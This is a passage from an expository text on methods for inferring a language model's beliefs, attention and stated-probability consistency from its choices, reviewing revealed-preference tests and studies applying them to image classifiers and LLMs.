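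Morris's method assumes logical omniscience, as any framework built only on consistent states must. The system in the example meets this assumption despite its error. It is never certain of {1}, the event "only the west camera reported", so it lacks the premise from which the conclusion would follow. The assumption fails if a system is told in a prompt that the east camera sent no message, accepts this and the rules about the cameras, but still keeps zone 2 open. It has then missed a logical consequence of what it knows, which Lipman's extension can represent but Morris's framework cannot.

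### A procedure for language models

To apply the method to a language model, the observer writes one prompt for each state. Each prompt contains the messages that arrive in that state, the rules about the cameras, and a statement that there were no other messages. The observer then varies one payoff at a time and measures whether the model's choice rate changes.

A proof by Lin in *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning* contains a simple test of certainty. An agent chooses between an act that gives a poor outcome in every state and one that gives the same poor outcome if A is true and a better outcome if A is false. The agent is indifferent if it is sure of A and otherwise prefers the second act. This test may fail for a language model, which could be sure of A and still pick the second act every time because that act is never worse.

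A small sure gain avoids such ties. Let accepting an offer gain 1 point whichever zone the suitcase is in, while declining pays nothing. The observer then replaces the gain in a single zone with a loss of 100 points. A model that gives that zone probability q and maximizes its average score should now decline if

$$(1-q) - 100q < 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{101}.$$

If the model keeps accepting, it gives the zone a probability of at most about 1 per cent. A larger loss lowers this limit, but no finite loss can distinguish a very small probability from zero. These payoffs test the weaker notion of belief, because they leave no ties for a second distribution to break.

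A system that overlooks missing messages would choose as follows:

| Messages in the prompt | Loss in zone 1 | Loss in zone 2 | Loss in zone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| west | decline | decline | accept |
| west and east | accept | decline | accept |
| east | accept | decline | decline |

A system that notices them would differ in only two cells. With a loss in zone 2, it would accept when only one camera had reported. The other seven cells test whether the model understands the cameras and the payoffs. The observer can read the set of possible zones from each row and compare the sets to check the introspection properties, without asking the model about its beliefs.

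Sampled choices never show exact indifference, so the observer needs to fix a tolerance before the test, say 5 percentage points. The observer then counts a zone as excluded only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in the acceptance rate lies within 5 points of zero. Suppose a model accepts 190 times out of 200 with the original payoffs and 188 times out of 200 with a loss in zone 3. The rate falls by 1 point, and the interval runs from a rise of 2.7 points to a fall of 4.7, so the observer counts zone 3 as excluded. With only 50 replies per prompt, the interval would extend about 7.8 points either side of zero even if the model accepted 47 times in both cases. The observer could not then conclude that the zone is excluded, although a conventional test would find no significant difference.

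The argument for conjunction also fails when a tolerance is allowed. A loss in zone 1 and a loss in zone 3 might each lower acceptance by 4 points, which is within the limit, but together lower it by 8, which exceeds the limit. To test whether the model is certain that the suitcase is in zone 2, the observer must therefore change the payoffs in zones 1 and 3 at the same time.

A single clear shift in the system's choices shows that an outcome matters, provided that nothing else in the prompt has changed. But testing can't prove that an event is null, because the definition covers every possible pair of acts and an experiment can try only a few. Repeating the test with other gains and losses makes a finding of certainty more credible.

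### Telling certainty from an ignored payoff

A model that ignores the loss in zone 3 will also keep accepting, whatever it believes. This is a serious risk because many models respond little to stated payoffs. The models that Wang and colleagues tested would seem certain that their answers were right if we judged only by their insensitivity to penalties.

As a control, make the same payoff change in a prompt where zone 3 is still possible. A prompt that says the suitcase is in zone 3 would be too easy, because a model could pass by looking up the payoff for the zone named. If a model habitually picks the likeliest zone and uses only the payoff there, its choice will also stay the same when the loss is in a zone to which it gives a probability of 10 per cent, and the main test would wrongly indicate certainty.

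A better control gives zone 3 a small probability. If the prompt puts the chance at 5 per cent, accepting loses 4.05 points on average, so a model that uses the payoff should decline. If it declines here but still accepts in the main test, it probably treats zone 3 as excluded. If it accepts in both, the observer can't infer its beliefs from the main test. But if the model declines at a stated chance of 5 per cent and accepts at 2 per cent, accepting in the main test shows only that its own probability for the zone is probably below 5 per cent.

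The observer can also make the opposite mistake, because a loss of 100 points may lower acceptance even when it applies to a zone that the model has ruled out. To check for this, the observer can add the sentence "The suitcase is not in zone 3" and apply the loss to zone 3. If acceptance still falls, either the large number is lowering it or the model treats the sentence as uncertain, and the observer cannot take a similar fall in the main test as evidence that the model treats the zone as possible.

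## Finding how much of the available information reaches the choice

The certainty tests find the states that a system has ruled out. But most information only makes a state more or less probable, and a system may use just part of it. A model that reads ten pages of notes before deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease might act on only two lines. An observer can estimate how much of the information in the notes reaches the decision by comparing how often the model screens patients with the disease and patients without it.

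The economists Caplin and Dean (2015) developed a method for data of this kind in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. For each decision problem, the observer records how often the system takes each action in each state, and must also know the prior probability of each state and the payoffs. Ordinary choice data lack a record of the true state, and without it utilities and perception are conflated, according to Caplin (2016) in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*.

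### Revealed posteriors

Write μ(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, and P(a|ω) for the rate at which the system takes action a in that state. The *revealed posterior* of the action is the probability of each state given that the system took it:

$$\gamma^a(\omega) = \frac{\mu(\omega)\,P(a\mid\omega)}{\sum_{\nu}\mu(\nu)\,P(a\mid\nu)}.$$

Suppose 100 of the 200 patients in a test set have the disease, and the model screens 80 of them and 30 of the other 100. The revealed posterior of disease for the patients it screens is 80/110, or 0.727. The model declines to screen 20 patients with the disease and 70 without, so the revealed posterior for that group is 20/90, or 0.222.

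These figures describe groups of cases. The model may have been almost sure about some of the 110 patients it screened and unsure about others, in which case 0.727 is an average over them. If the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, 0.727 may not match even its average belief.

### No improving action switches

Caplin and Dean's first requirement is that each action be the best one available at its own revealed posterior. If u(a, ω) is the payoff from action a in state ω, then for every action a that the system takes and every alternative b,

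$$\sum_\omega \gamma^a(\omega)\,u(a,\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_\omega \gamma^a(\omega)\,u(b,\omega).$$

Caplin and Dean call this condition *no improving action switches*. A system violates the condition if it would score higher by replacing one action with another every time it takes the first.

In the screening example, suppose screening gains 1 point if the patient has the disease and loses 3 points if not, while declining scores 0. Screening is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is at least 0.75, but the revealed posterior is 0.727. The model gains 80 points from the patients with the disease and loses 90 from the others. It would score higher by screening no one, so it fails the test. With the same choices, it would pass at any threshold between 0.222 and 0.727.

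The observer can apply this test without knowing what information the model extracted from the notes. If screening had been the best action every time the model chose it, given the information extracted, it would also have been the best action on average across those cases. Failing the test therefore shows that at least some of the decisions to screen were mistaken, given the stated prior and payoffs.

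But the model may have used a different prior or different payoffs. If it assumed that 60 per cent of the patients had the disease, the same screening rates would give a posterior of 0.8, and screening would be justified under that assumption. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by stating the base rate in the prompt, and can check separately whether the model adopts the payoffs.

Narrow failures also take a lot of data to detect. The observer would need about 1,600 patients in each state to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shortfall from 0.75 to 0.727 at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

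### No improving attention cycles

The action-switch condition tests whether a system acts well on the information it has. A system may also attend more closely to some problems than to others. If attention uses limited resources, it makes sense to give more of it to problems where more depends on the answer. Economists call this *rational inattention*. The agent chooses its information structure by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the resources needed to get the information.

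Suppose a system faces two problems, each with two equally likely states. A correct answer earns the stake and a wrong one earns nothing.

| Problem | Accuracy | Average payoff | Average payoff with the other problem's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Stake of 10 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | | 7.9 | 9.7 |

If accuracy is the same in both states, the revealed posterior in favour of each answer is 0.9 or 0.7, so the system passes the action-switch test. But its information is better in the problem where little is at stake. Swapping the two accuracy levels would raise its total from 7.9 to 9.7 without requiring any additional information.

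No cost of information can explain this pattern. Buying the better information at a stake of 1 is justified only if the extra cost is at most the extra payoff of 0.2, and going without it at a stake of 10 is justified only if the extra cost is at least 2. If the accuracies were reversed, with 0.7 at the low stake and 0.9 at the high one, any extra cost between 0.2 and 2 would explain the behaviour, so the data would give a range for the cost instead of a single value.

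Caplin and Dean's general condition, *no improving attention cycles*, covers any number of problems. Let G(A, π) be the highest average payoff attainable in problem A with information structure π. For any cycle of problems A₁, …, Aₙ with observed structures π₁, …, πₙ, giving each problem the next one's structure (and the last problem the first one's) must not raise the total:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} G(A_j,\pi_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} G(A_j,\pi_{j+1}), \qquad \pi_{n+1}=\pi_1.$$

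Checking pairs of problems is not enough. For example, three tasks might be based on a patient's file that records three independent yes-or-no facts, X, Y and Z. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The points below are what the system gains on average from knowing a fact instead of guessing it.

| Task | Fact the system learns | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
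| 1 | X | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Y | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Z | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The system earns 2 points in each task, or 6 in all. Swapping the information from any two tasks lowers their combined payoff from 4 to 3. But if the system learned Y in task 1, Z in task 2 and X in task 3, it would earn 9 in total.

If the system passes both tests, a suitable cost function always exists. Caplin and Dean prove this by treating the observed information structures as goods to be assigned to problems. If no reassignment raises the total payoff, a standard result on assignment problems guarantees a set of prices at which each problem's own structure is the best purchase. Those prices serve as the information costs. The costs can also be chosen so that better information never costs less and having no information costs zero, so assuming these two properties gives an observer nothing more to test.

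Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) connect the condition to older tests of whether shoppers' purchases maximize some utility function. They also study a weaker version, which lets the observer multiply all the payoffs in each problem by a positive number chosen for that problem. (They credit Chambers and colleagues with a related generalization in 2020.) The system with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 fails the original condition but passes the weaker one if a point in the low-stake problem counts for at least ten times as much as a point in the high-stake one. The three-task system fails both, because each task would benefit from the next one's information however the payoffs are scaled.

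A system that attends equally to everything also passes. If its accuracy is 0.8 at both stakes, exchanging its information changes nothing. A pass may therefore mean only that the system ignored the stake.

### What the choices leave hidden

Suppose the model in the screening example forms one of three impressions of each patient:

| Impression | Rate among patients with the disease | Rate among patients without it | Probability of disease |
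|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sign of disease | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.833 |
| Weak sign of disease | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No sign of disease | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.222 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model screens after a strong or a weak sign. It therefore screens 80 per cent of the patients with the disease and 30 per cent of the others, as a model with only two impressions would. Because the model makes the same choice after either sign, its choices reveal only a merged group with a posterior of 0.727.

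The structure an observer recovers is the least informative one that could have produced the choices. Caplin and Dean prove this by showing that *garbling* can turn any structure consistent with the data into the recovered one. Garbling means randomly replacing each signal with another, using probabilities that do not depend on the state. Here, it relabels both signs of disease as "screen". Garbling cannot add information, so the system had at least as much information as its choices reveal.

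This limit does not cause false failures in the attention test. In each problem, the recovered structure gives the same payoff as the system's true one, because both lead to the same choices. When the observer reassigns recovered structures to other problems, the resulting payoffs may understate what the true structures would earn. If the reassigned payoffs still add up to more than the system's total, the true structures' payoffs would too.

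The limit allows false passes. At a threshold of 0.7, the model should stop screening after a weak sign, because the probability of disease is only 0.6. If it continues screening, the posterior for the whole group is still 0.727, so the model passes the action-switch test even though it handles 25 per cent of the patients wrongly.

Changing the payoffs can reveal more of the structure. If the model stops screening after a weak sign when the threshold rises to 0.7, its screening rates fall to 50 and 10 per cent. A model with only two impressions would keep screening at the same rates. The fall therefore shows that the model distinguishes strong from weak signs, as long as it reads the notes in the same way at both thresholds. Under rational inattention, the way it reads them may depend on the payoffs, so the observer would need further evidence that the reading had not changed.

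### Measuring the share that is used

To find how much of the available information reaches the choice, the observer must first measure what was available. Suppose the notes contain a test result that is positive for 90 per cent of patients with the disease and 10 per cent of the others. Suppose also that screening earns 1 point if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise, so the threshold is 0.5. Following the test result would earn an average of 0.4 points per patient. The model's rates of 80 and 30 per cent earn 0.25, and the best average with no information is zero. The model therefore captures 62.5 per cent of the test result's value.

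The share depends on the payoffs. If screening a healthy patient loses 3 points, following the test result earns 0.3 points per patient, while the information revealed by the model's choices is worth nothing, because the best policy based on it is never to screen. Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty measured in bits, does not depend on payoffs. The test result provides 0.53 bits about the disease and the model's choices provide 0.19, a share of 36 per cent. These shares are lower limits, since the model may have information that its choices do not show. They also do not explain why information was lost, because a model that read every line but failed to combine two of them could make the same choices as one that skipped a line.

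### Tests on image classifiers

Vikram Krishnamurthy, an engineer at Cornell University, and his colleagues have applied the two tests to neural networks under the name *Bayesian revealed preference*. The first of these studies, *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021), examined networks that sort small colour images into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The state is the true class and the action is the class the network predicts. For each of five network designs and three training schedules, the researchers compared 20 networks, trained for 10 to 200 passes through the data, on 10,000 test images. They treated the 20 networks as agents with a common cost of information, which they took to represent the cost of learning accurate features in training.

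Every set of networks passed both tests. But Caplin and Dean assume that the observer knows the payoffs, while this study estimated a separate utility function for each network, which makes the tests much weaker. In the example with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, an observer who can choose the stakes can explain the difference by assigning higher stakes to the first problem.

With a separate utility function for each network, in fact, no data can fail. Let $\gamma_k^a$ be the revealed posterior of action a for network k, and assign the utility

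$$u_k(a,\omega) = 2\gamma_k^a(\omega) - \sum_\nu \gamma_k^a(\nu)^2.$$

At any belief γ, the average utility of action a is then the sum of the squared entries of γ minus the squared distance between γ and $\gamma_k^a$. This distance is zero at the action's own revealed posterior, so no other action has a higher average utility there. Let the cost of an information structure be the sum of the squared entries of each posterior it produces, averaged over those posteriors. Every network's own structure then gives a net payoff of zero, and any other structure gives zero or less. Both conditions therefore hold for any set of choices, including those of a network that mislabels every image.

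Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy recognize that a utility of zero for everything would pass trivially, so they report the margin by which the networks pass, scaled by the size of the utilities. The average margin was 0.0087, which they describe as large. The construction above already gives a margin above zero whenever different labels, and different networks, have different revealed posteriors, so the margin is better understood as a measure of how informative and distinct the networks' labels are. They note that uniformly random labels would score zero. The margin averaged about 0.0035 for LeNet and AlexNet, and 0.0122 for the other three designs, which are usually more accurate.

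A stricter version of the test used the same utility function for all 20 networks. They passed again, with an average margin of 0.0004, about a twentieth of the earlier figure. This result is still weak evidence of rational inattention. If every network has the same payoffs, exchanging their information leaves their total payoff unchanged, so the attention test cannot fail. The action-switch test can fail, but any reasonably accurate classifier passes it with a utility of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, because the images it gives a label belong to that class more often than to any other single class.

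The study's predictions are more informative because they could have been wrong. The researchers trained networks on images with several levels of added noise, fitted utilities at each level, and interpolated between them to predict accuracy at a level they had left out. The largest error for any class and design was 5.9 percentage points. Interpolating the accuracies themselves would be a natural comparison, since it requires neither utilities nor costs. The results would support the economic model if its predictions were more accurate than those from this simpler method.

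### Tests on language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025, first circulated in 2024) extended the approach to language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*. In one experiment, an agent based on a Llama model graded hate speech in online comments from 0 (none) to 5 (most intense). The researchers collected 200 pairs of true and chosen grades, and fitted the utilities that passed the tests by the widest margin. The utilities were higher for correct grades than for most errors, and highest for correctly identifying the most toxic comments.

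The sample is small for this purpose. Six true grades and six possible answers make 36 combinations, with fewer than six observations each on average. The agent was also designed to behave much as the theory requires. In the design the paper describes, the language model answers yes-or-no questions about a comment, and a separate program applies Bayes' rule to the answers and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. A good fit would therefore partly reflect that program.

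In a second experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini without such a program. The model read Amazon product reviews and answered three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the reviewer would recommend the product, praised its durability and found that it met expectations. The eight combinations of answers were the actions, and the state was whether the product was good or bad, judged by its average over at least 1,000 ratings. The researchers treated reviews with different numbers of stars as separate decision problems and again estimated a utility function for each. The fitted utilities were nearly the same for good and bad products in one-star reviews, and differed more as the number of stars rose.

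The number of stars is a poor substitute for a stake because it changes the review's content but not the model's reward for a correct answer. It probably also changes the prior, which the theory holds fixed, since good products receive a larger share of five-star reviews than of one-star reviews. One-star reviews of good and bad products may read alike. The model would then give similar answers for both, and the fitted utilities would reflect the similarity of the reviews rather than the model's preferences.

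Jain and Krishnamurthy conclude that language-model agents "act as rationally bounded Bayesian agents". Their tests do not support a claim this strong, because any choices can pass when utilities are fitted separately to each problem.

### Whether the fitted utility is stable

In Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's results, small changes in training sometimes reversed the fitted utilities, which suggests that the utilities don't describe anything lasting about a network. Of the many utility functions that fit, they chose the sparsest, meaning the one with the smallest total size after scaling. For the VGG16 design under the first training schedule, the utility of labelling a truck correctly was 170.69, and for a ship it was 1.43. They interpreted this as giving trucks about 100 times the priority of ships. Under the second schedule, which differed only in how quickly the training steps shrank,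 the figures were 11.90 for trucks and 145.99 for ships.

The networks may have differed that much, or the rule for picking the sparsest solution may have selected different utilities from among several that fit almost equally well. Either way, an observer would not be justified in saying that VGG16 networks care more about trucks. To check such a claim, the observer could find the full range of utilities that fit, report only the comparisons that hold across all of them, and test whether those comparisons predict choices in new problems.

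Krishnamurthy's (2025) monograph on inferring a system's goals from its actions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, argues that a single best estimate of a utility function is not useful, because many functions explain the same choices. It recommends estimating the whole set of such functions and using that set to predict future behaviour. The objection in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* to letting utilities vary from case to case also applies to fitting utilities separately for each problem. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* avoids this objection by fitting one set of costs to many decisions, so a model's decisions can fail to fit.

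### Two meanings of attention

Jain and Krishnamurthy motivate their approach with an analogy between rational inattention and *self-attention*, which a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) uses to combine information from different parts of a text. They call self-attention "a special type of rational inattention mechanism" because both give some information more weight than the rest.

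Self-attention only loosely resembles attention in economics, which is a choice of how much to learn when learning more takes more effort. Self-attention assigns weights to the words in the context, and training shapes those weights to improve the model's output. A standard transformer does the same amount of computation on prompts of equal length, whether they mention a stake of 1 point or 10. Putting a large weight on a word also takes no more computation than putting a small one on it. The weights therefore need not reflect any trade-off between accuracy and effort.

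The behavioural tests use only choices, states and payoffs, so passing them cannot show that self-attention works as economic attention does. The five image-classifier designs also passed, and none of them contains self-attention. To establish the connection, researchers would have to measure self-attention inside the model and show that it responds to stakes as a cost of attention would require.

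Language models can put more effort into a decision by writing a longer chain of reasoning or opening more documents. Jain and Krishnamurthy also mention larger models and longer contexts as ways to gain accuracy by using more computation, although the user usually chooses those.

### A stricter test for language models

An experimenter can make the attention test informative again by setting the payoffs in advance and varying nothing else. Each model receives the same patients' notes at two stakes, in separate contexts. Every prompt includes the base rate and the payoffs, which are 1 or 10 points for a correct decision, depending on the stakes, and nothing for a wrong one. The threshold is 0.5 at both stakes, so a model that applies the payoffs to fixed beliefs should make the same decisions at both.

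If accuracy is lower at the higher stake, the model fails the test in the same way as the system with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7. If accuracy does not change, the model passes, but only higher accuracy at the higher stake would be positive evidence of costly attention. Detecting a rise from 80 to 85 per cent would take about 900 cases at each stake, if the cases are independent.

Accuracy could rise with the stakes even if the model uses the same information, because it might choose less randomly when more depends on the answer. The experimenter can look for extra effort directly by recording how much the model writes and which documents it opens before it decides. Limiting the reasoning to the same length at low and high stakes would then show whether the gain depends on the extra reasoning.

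## Testing whether a stated probability accounts for the choices

The tests so far infer beliefs from choices alone. An observer can also ask a language model for a probability directly. The answer helps explain the model's decisions only if it reflects what the model acts on. Checking the answer's accuracy does not show this, because a model may report and act on the same mistaken belief, or report an accurate probability that plays no part in its decisions.

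*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, describes a way to test whether a model's stated probabilities account for its decisions. The observer gives the model a patient's details and asks for the probability of a disease. In a separate context, the observer gives the same details and asks for a decision, so the model cannot choose an action just to match a number it has already written, as people in experiments sometimes do. The observer also knows whether each patient has the disease, and checks whether a near-rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could make the same decisions.

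### Near-rational choice

An exact maximizer of expected utility never varies its choice at a given belief, except when options tie, but language models often do. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a wider class of agents, called *perturbed utility maximizers*. An agent of this kind chooses how often to take each action. Write λ for a list of choice probabilities, one for each action a, and P(ω|x) for the agent's belief in state ω after it receives information x. The agent picks the list that solves

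$$\max_{\lambda}\;\left\{\sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\omega P(\omega\mid x)\,u(a,\omega)\;-\;C(\lambda)\right\}.$$

The first term is expected utility. The second, C, is a strictly convex penalty (its graph curves upwards), which usually leads the agent to mix its choices. With the penalty Σ λₐ log λₐ, the odds of one action over another equal e raised to the difference in their expected utilities. Suppose screening is worth 4 points if the patient has the disease and −1 if not, while declining is worth 0. An exact maximizer would switch from never screening to always screening when its probability of disease passed 20 per cent. The perturbed agent screens 38 per cent of the time when that probability is 10 per cent, 50 per cent when it is 20 per cent, and 88 per cent when it is 60 per cent.

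Other penalties describe some forms of rational inattention and agents that stay close to a default policy, as developers often train language models to do. The observer doesn't need to know the penalty or the utilities. The only restriction is that the utilities depend on the action and the state, not on the individual case.

### What a decision adds to the stated probability

The first condition is that the stated probability be *sufficient*, meaning that once the observer knows it, the model's action should give no further information about the true state. In the formula above, the agent's information affects its choice only through its belief. An agent that holds the same belief about 100 patients screens each with the same probability, so it is no more likely to screen those who are ill than those who are not.

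Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease. It screens 50 patients, of whom 25 have the disease, and declines to screen the other 50, of whom 5 have it. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but the disease rate is 50 per cent among the patients the model screens and 10 per cent among the rest. The model therefore uses information in its decisions that its stated probability leaves out.

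Unusual preferences cannot explain this pattern, because the argument holds for any utilities and any penalty. Yamin and colleagues also prove the result for agents that weigh gains, losses and probabilities as people do in prospect theory, a leading psychological account of choice under risk. But a model can pass the test trivially by reporting random numbers and acting at random, because its actions then give no information about the state, whatever it reports.

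### Whether choices follow the stated probability

The second condition rules out cases like this one by requiring choices to move with the stated probability. With two actions, the model should screen more often, or at least no less often, when it states a higher probability. A third action complicates the comparison:

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% |
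| Middle | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Deferral first becomes more common and then less common, which is reasonable for an intermediate option. The condition therefore applies to all the actions together. Write $q_a(p)$ for the rate at which the model takes action a when it states probability p, and $d_a$ for how much more the action is worth if the patient has the disease than if not. For any p lower than p′, the condition is

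$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

The condition follows from two inequalities. At p, the agent does at least as well with its own choice rates as with its rates at p′, and at p′ it does at least as well with its rates there as with its rates at p. Adding the inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves the condition. With more than two states, a general version called *cyclic monotonicity* applies, which requires that around any cycle of beliefs, using the choice rates from each belief at the next one does not raise total expected utility. This resembles Caplin and Dean's condition on attention.

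The observer does not know the values $d_a$, so the test searches for values between 0 and 1 that make the sum's smallest rise from one step to the next, called the margin, as large as possible. In the table, values of 0 for ruling out, 0.57 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing give sums of 0.11, 0.44 and 0.77, so the margin is 0.33. A negative margin means that the sum falls at some step whatever the values are.

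### Why these two conditions are enough

If a model meets both conditions, one can construct a perturbed utility maximizer that holds the stated probabilities and behaves identically. (The penalty in this construction is convex, but may have straight sections.) With two actions, the construction is short:

1. Choose utilities for which the advantage of screening, Δ(p), rises with the stated probability p.
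2. An agent that maximizes λΔ(p) − C(λ) screens at the rate λ where the slope of C equals Δ(p). Set the slope at each observed screening rate to the matching Δ(p).
3. Higher stated probabilities go with higher screening rates and higher values of Δ(p), so the slope of C rises with the rate. That makes C convex, as the definition requires.

The agent then chooses as the model does at every stated probability. By the first condition, the true state has no further effect on the model's choice, so the agent also matches how often each action occurs in each state. Yamin and colleagues prove the general case with a theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. Without assumptions about the utilities or the penalty, no other test of the same data can show that the stated probabilities differ from the model's beliefs.

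With two states, both conditions depend only on the order of the stated probabilities, so a model can pass while misreporting its beliefs. Suppose a model always reports half of its real belief and screens whenever that belief exceeds 50 per cent. It then screens whenever its stated probability exceeds 25 per cent, so its decisions still follow its reports and it passes. The observer would conclude that the model considers a missed case three times as bad as a needless test, when it considers them equally bad. To detect the distortion, the observer needs decisions with known payoffs.

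### Results on medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real records, one on structural heart disease and the other on diabetes or prediabetes. The other two used probability models that a paediatric specialist had built for infants with fever and for infants who cry persistently. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout. For each combination of task and model, they drew 200 cases and ran the prompts five times per case.

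The decision prompt asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers turned the two answers into one of three actions: diagnose, rule out or defer. The prompt described a positive decision as meaning the patient was "likely" to have the condition, so these decisions are close to statements of belief. Decisions with stated consequences might follow the model's stated probabilities less closely.

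All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test. The researchers measured how much information the action gave about the state once the stated probability was known, and every 95 per cent confidence interval lay above zero. To judge the size of the failures, they also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the disease from the stated probability, with and without the action. The gain is the percentage by which adding the action reduced the average squared error.

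| Model | Average gain | Tasks with a clear gain | Tasks with clearly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A 5 per cent gain is small. It would reduce a squared error of 0.200 to 0.190, whereas knowing the action reduces the error by 19 per cent in the example of the 100 patients. Gains varied widely by task, averaging 16 per cent for heart disease and 2 per cent for fever. Llama's gain for diabetes was about 30 per cent.

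Only eight of the 16 combinations had a prediction gain whose interval lay above zero. Repeated replies may explain part of the difference between the two measures. Suppose a model states the same probability for two patients, only one of whom is ill, and always diagnoses one and never the other. The action then predicts the state perfectly within this pair, whichever patient the model diagnoses, and five replies about each patient can make two cases look like ten. The random-forest comparison avoids this problem because the researchers kept all replies about a patient together when they split the data for training and testing.

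Choices were clearly monotone in nine of the 16 combinations, although three only just qualified, with lower confidence limits of 0.003 or less. In six others, the results were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way, but did not show a clear rise at every step. The remaining combination, Llama on fever, violated the condition. No model clearly passed on diabetes. Llama's decisions about crying infants had the largest margin, 0.27, but also gave the most information beyond the stated probability. A model's decisions can therefore follow its stated probability closely and still depend on much that the probability leaves out.

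### Noise in the stated probability

Noise in a model's stated probabilities can make it fail the sufficiency test even if it withholds no information. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same prompt, the stated probabilities varied with an average standard deviation of about 0.10.

Suppose a model accurately believes that the probability of illness is 20 per cent for half the patients and 40 per cent for the others. Each report of its belief is 10 points too high or too low, with equal probability. The patients with a report of 30 per cent are then an even mixture of the two groups. If the model screens patients whenever its belief is above 30 per cent, then among patients with that report, 40 per cent of those it screens are ill, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The stated probability fails the test, although the model acts on its belief and reports it correctly on average. Averaging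 several reports per patient before the test would reduce this problem. Smolin and Wilder, whose model of belief builds on the same two conditions, treat the stated probability as one noisy measurement among several.

Yamin and colleagues also considered whether poor calibration explained the failures. They adjusted the stated probabilities to match observed disease rates while preserving their order, and all 16 combinations still failed. This is not surprising, because sufficiency depends on which patients receive the same number, not on its value. The adjustment can also discard information by merging different stated probabilities into one, and the measured failure grew in 15 of the 16 cases.

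The researchers also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, a rule under which honest reporting gives the best expected score. This changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the original prompt did. Llama's typically changed by 22 points, compared with 10 between repetitions, so the results of testing Llama also depend on how the request is worded.

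### Bets on forecasting questions

Bets at known prices test the size of stated probabilities as well as their order. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They obtained each model's probability, then showed it a market probability and asked it to bet up to 100 dollars.

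Suppose the market puts an event at 40 per cent, and a model with 100 dollars to bet puts it at 55 per cent. If the model maximizes its average winnings, it should bet all 100 dollars on the event. If it maximizes the average logarithm of its wealth, it should bet a fraction (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) of its money, or 25 dollars. In both cases it should bet on the side it considers more likely than the market does.

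Models bet on the side their own probability favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, under both goals and with both ways of measuring that probability. In many of these cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet on the wrong side more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bets, on average, than if they had never bet at all.

The models could mostly do the betting task. When the market mispriced a fair coin toss, every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side. Each model's bets under the two goals also agreed closely, with a correlation in direction of about 85 to 90 per cent. Something stable seems to guide the bets, but it is not the probability the model gives when asked.

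The experiment's design could explain part of the discrepancy. The models saw the market probability only when they bet, and a forecast by many people is evidence about the event. A model that moved partway towards the market should make smaller bets but not change sides. The prompt's wording is a stronger possible explanation. The betting prompt printed in the paper illustrates only a bet on "Yes", while the coin-toss prompt illustrates a bet on each side. If models tended to copy the example, they would bet consistently under both goals, often against their stated probabilities, and still pass the coin-toss control. The models are also older than GPT-5.6 Terra, which followed instructed thresholds closely in Smolin and Wilder's tests.

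Pal and colleagues found that models with better calibrated probabilities did not reliably bet more consistently with those probabilities. The correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and how they measured the probability. But with seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so these results are weak evidence for or against a relationship.

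In another experiment, similar to the monotonicity test, the researchers challenged a model's answers and recorded whether it kept them. A model should keep its answers more often when it is more confident in them, and GPT-4o generally did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the result depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On short factual questions, the rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer was 0.64 when they measured confidence by how often the model's repeated answers agreed, but −0.89 when they used the probability it gave to "true" when asked about its answer. A failure can therefore come from a poor measure of belief or from inconsistent behaviour.

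### Coherence across information sets

The tests so far compare a probability with the actions a model takes on the same information. Another check compares the probabilities a model states when given different information. By the *law of iterated expectation*, the model's probability given some facts must equal the average of the probabilities it would hold after learning one more fact, weighted by the probability it gives each possible value of that fact.

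Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has diabetes at 30 per cent, without knowing whether the patient is obese. It puts the chance of obesity at 40 per cent, and the chance of diabetes at 60 per cent if the patient is obese and 20 per cent if not. The weighted average is

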